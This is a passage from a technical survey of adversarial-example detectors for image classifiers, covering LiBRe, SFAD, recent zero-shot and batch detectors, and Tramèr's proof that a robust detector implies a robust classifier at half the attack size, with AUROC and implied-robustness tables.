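To make this score high on attacked images, Deng and colleagues add uniform random noise to training images and reward the copies for producing different features. The reward for a noisy image is the squared distance between the features of two randomly chosen copies, up to a cap. They set the cap at 0.5 for ImageNet because clean images usually had a variance below that.

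The table compares AUROCs for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 16/255. The density and LID detectors had the advantage of training separately on each attack. The "Bayesian last layers" network gives every weight in its last few layers a normal distribution instead of using copies.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 63.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| LID | 84.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
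| Monte Carlo dropout, feature variance | 60.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Bayesian last layers, without noise training | 2.9% | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Bayesian last layers, with noise training | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| LiBRe, feature variance | 100% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| LiBRe, class-probability variance | 70.8% | 36.1% | 10.7% |

The reversal appears here too, but the attack it affects depends on what the detector measures. Without noise training, the Bayesian network's features varied less on FGSM images than on clean ones, so it scored the FGSM images as less likely to be adversarial. When LiBRe used class-probability variance, it made this error on PGD and C&W images rather than on FGSM images.

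Noise training, which trains the network to become more uncertain when an image changes, seems to account for most of LiBRe's detection performance. It raised the Bayesian network's AUROC on FGSM from 2.9% to 99.0%. LiBRe's other features also help. When every image in a training batch went to the same copy, LiBRe's AUROC on FGSM was only 43.3%.

LiBRe relies on training that encourages it to be uncertain about noisy images, whereas Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues wanted their detectors to ignore such noise. The published AUROCs compare attacked images with normal ones, so they don't show whether LiBRe can distinguish an attack from harmless noise. On ImageNet, the training noise also had a maximum size between 8/255 and 32/255, a range centred on the size of the test attacks. LiBRe's designers used the approximate strength of the attacks, although training didn't require knowing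 their type.

LiBRe takes little compute to run. It processed 32 ImageNet photographs in about 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.035 for the original network. Its accuracy was 76.19%, compared with 76.13% for the original. LiBRe also works on tasks other than classification. In an object detector, which locates and labels objects in a photograph, its AUROC was 95.7% on FGSM and 93.6% on BIM, though the quality of the object detections dropped slightly.

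#### SFAD

*Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) presents SFAD, a detector trained only on clean images. SFAD feeds the outputs of the classifier's last three layers into three small additional classifiers, which process these features by, for example, adding noise or compressing and reconstructing them. A fourth classifier combines the three sets of class probabilities. Each of the four also learns a selection score, which estimates whether it should accept or reject the image.

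SFAD flags an image if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The fourth classifier's highest class probability is too low.
- Any of the four selection scores is too low.
- The fourth classifier disagrees with the original network's label.

Aldahdooh and colleagues set each threshold to reject at most 10% of clean images. In their comparison with other detectors, the overall false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.9%, about twice the usual 5%.

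Among attacked images that fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier, SFAD flagged 75.6% of FGSM images at ε = 0.05 and 99.4% at ε = 0.2. It also flagged 89.3% of DeepFool images and 87.4% of C&W images, but only 57.7% of PGD images at ε = 0.05 and 68.7% at ε = 0.2. In a comparison at ε = 0.03 and 0.06, SFAD averaged 80.1% on FGSM and 41.2% on PGD, while a LID detector trained with attacked images scored 76.2% on FGSM and 96.8% on PGD.

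SFAD isn't trained on attacks, but it relies on an attacked image making some classifier uncertain or causing a disagreement between classifiers. PGD can produce images that do neither. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the disagreement rule caught only 0.02% of PGD images, so the fourth classifier nearly always gave the same label as the original network. Without the extra feature processing, SFAD flagged or correctly classified just 0.22% of PGD images, compared with 66.7% for the full version. On FGSM at the same ε, the version without this processing did slightly better than the full one (91.4% vs. 89.8%).

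Even the full version of SFAD did badly on PGD images that the attacker made with a substitute network. At ε = 0.1, it flagged or correctly classified only 17.7% of images made with one substitute network and 13.9% of those made with another. For FGSM, it reached 89.5% and 86.2%, so testing only on FGSM would have shown almost no sign of this problem.

#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent detectors are still trained on attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) is one, but it measures features of the image itself rather than of the classifier's response to it. The paper tests 16 combinations in which the training and test attacks differ, using FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images, and reports large gains over earlier detectors. Since the features describe the image, a good result could mean that different attacks leave similar visible traces, whether or not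 they change the classifier's answer.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* uses no labelled adversarial examples, so it doesn't depend on a training attack. It combines similarity scores from CLIP into one detection score, where higher values mean an attack is more likely. Someone still has to choose whether high or low values count as suspicious.

Zhou and colleagues' batch test, USAD, avoids that choice because its variance statistic rises whether an attack increases or decreases the spread of the features. Its power still depends on the attack. In one set of tests with ε = 2/255, it flagged 99.8% of batches attacked with AutoAttack but 63.4% of those attacked with BIM. At 4/255, it flagged 100% and 98.9% of these batches, respectively. A detector that must judge images one at a time can't use this solution.

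### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Detectors of this kind have often failed against attackers who knew about them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detection. He proves that any detector that withstands every attack up to size ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every attack up to size ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use.

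#### The construction

Combine the original classifier and its detector into one system D, which either labels an image or rejects it. Call D robust at distance ε on an image x with correct label y if two conditions hold:

- D gives x the label y.
- For every image within distance ε of x, D either gives the label y or rejects it.

The first condition rules out a system that is safe only because it rejects everything. The second covers every change within the limit, including changes that no known attack would find.

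Now build a classifier C that must always give a label. Given an image x̂, which may or may not be attacked, C does the following:

1. It runs D on x̂. If D gives a label, C returns that label.
2. If D rejects x̂, C searches for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that D accepts, and returns D's label for x′.
3. If no such image exists, C guesses.

#### The proof

Suppose D is robust at distance ε on x, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ no more than ε/2 away. We need to show that C returns y.

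If D accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. C returns this label.

If D rejects x̂, the search in step 2 always finds an image, because the original image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts it. The search may find a different image x′, but x and x′ are both within ε/2 of x̂, so they are within ε of each other. D accepts x′, and the only label it can give within ε of x is y, so C returns y again.

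C is therefore robust at distance ε/2 on every image where D is robust at distance ε. C also labels at least as many clean images correctly as D, since it copies D's label whenever D gives one. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for the max norm, the L2 norm and any other distance metric.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Suppose a cat image is at 0 and ε is 8. D answers "cat" from −1 to 1, rejects other points within 8 of the image, and answers "dog" beyond that. If an attacker moves the image to 4, C searches from 0 to 8, finds only accepted points labelled "cat" and answers correctly. If the attacker moves it to 5, C searches from 1 to 9 and may find a "dog" point first.

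C is slow because it has to search for a nearby image that D accepts. An image has thousands of pixel values, and D usually contains a deep network, so no known efficient method is guaranteed to find one. But C needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be, so even a slow classifier with record robustness would be a surprise. He doesn't prove that extra computation can't help, and this is the least certain step in his argument.

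#### The reverse direction

A classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at distance ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. Suppose the detector accepts an attacked image x̂ that is within ε of x. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives the midpoint the same label as x̂, because the detector accepted x̂, and that label is correct, because the classifier is robust around x. So the label of x̂ is correct.

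This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean images can be lower than the original classifier's. If we ignore this and the computing time, letting a system reject images doubles the size of attack it can withstand. An increase from 4/255 to 8/255 is useful, but it's much smaller than many detection results seem to imply.

#### Applying it to published detectors

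Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each, he subtracted the classifier's error rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. For example, a classifier with a 5% error rate and a detector with 5% false alarms and 10% missed attacks would have a robust accuracy of at least 80%, if the tested attacks were the worst possible. He then compared each result with the accuracy of the best classifiers of the time under attacks half as large.

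| Detector | Dataset | Size of attack on detector | Robust accuracy implied by detection results | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 norm of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 norm of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | max norm of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. Tramèr thinks it more likely that these results don't hold for all attacks of the stated size than that the detectors achieved a breakthrough nobody had claimed. His main reason is that most of the studies tested only a fixed set of attacks.

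The comparison shows that a high detection rate on FGSM is weak evidence of how a detector will handle other images within ε. FGSM produces one image in that region, while the theorem requires the detector to handle all of them. BIM-b stays within the same kind of limit, and a detector trained on FGSM to look for high dropout variance missed nearly all BIM-b images. The comparison may be unfair to studies that never claimed to withstand every attack. Ma and colleagues, for example, present LID mainly as a way to characterise adversarial examples rather than as a complete defence.

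Results for certified systems, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier was robust to perturbations of 4/255 on 39% of images, and a certified detector was robust to perturbations of 8/255 on 37%.
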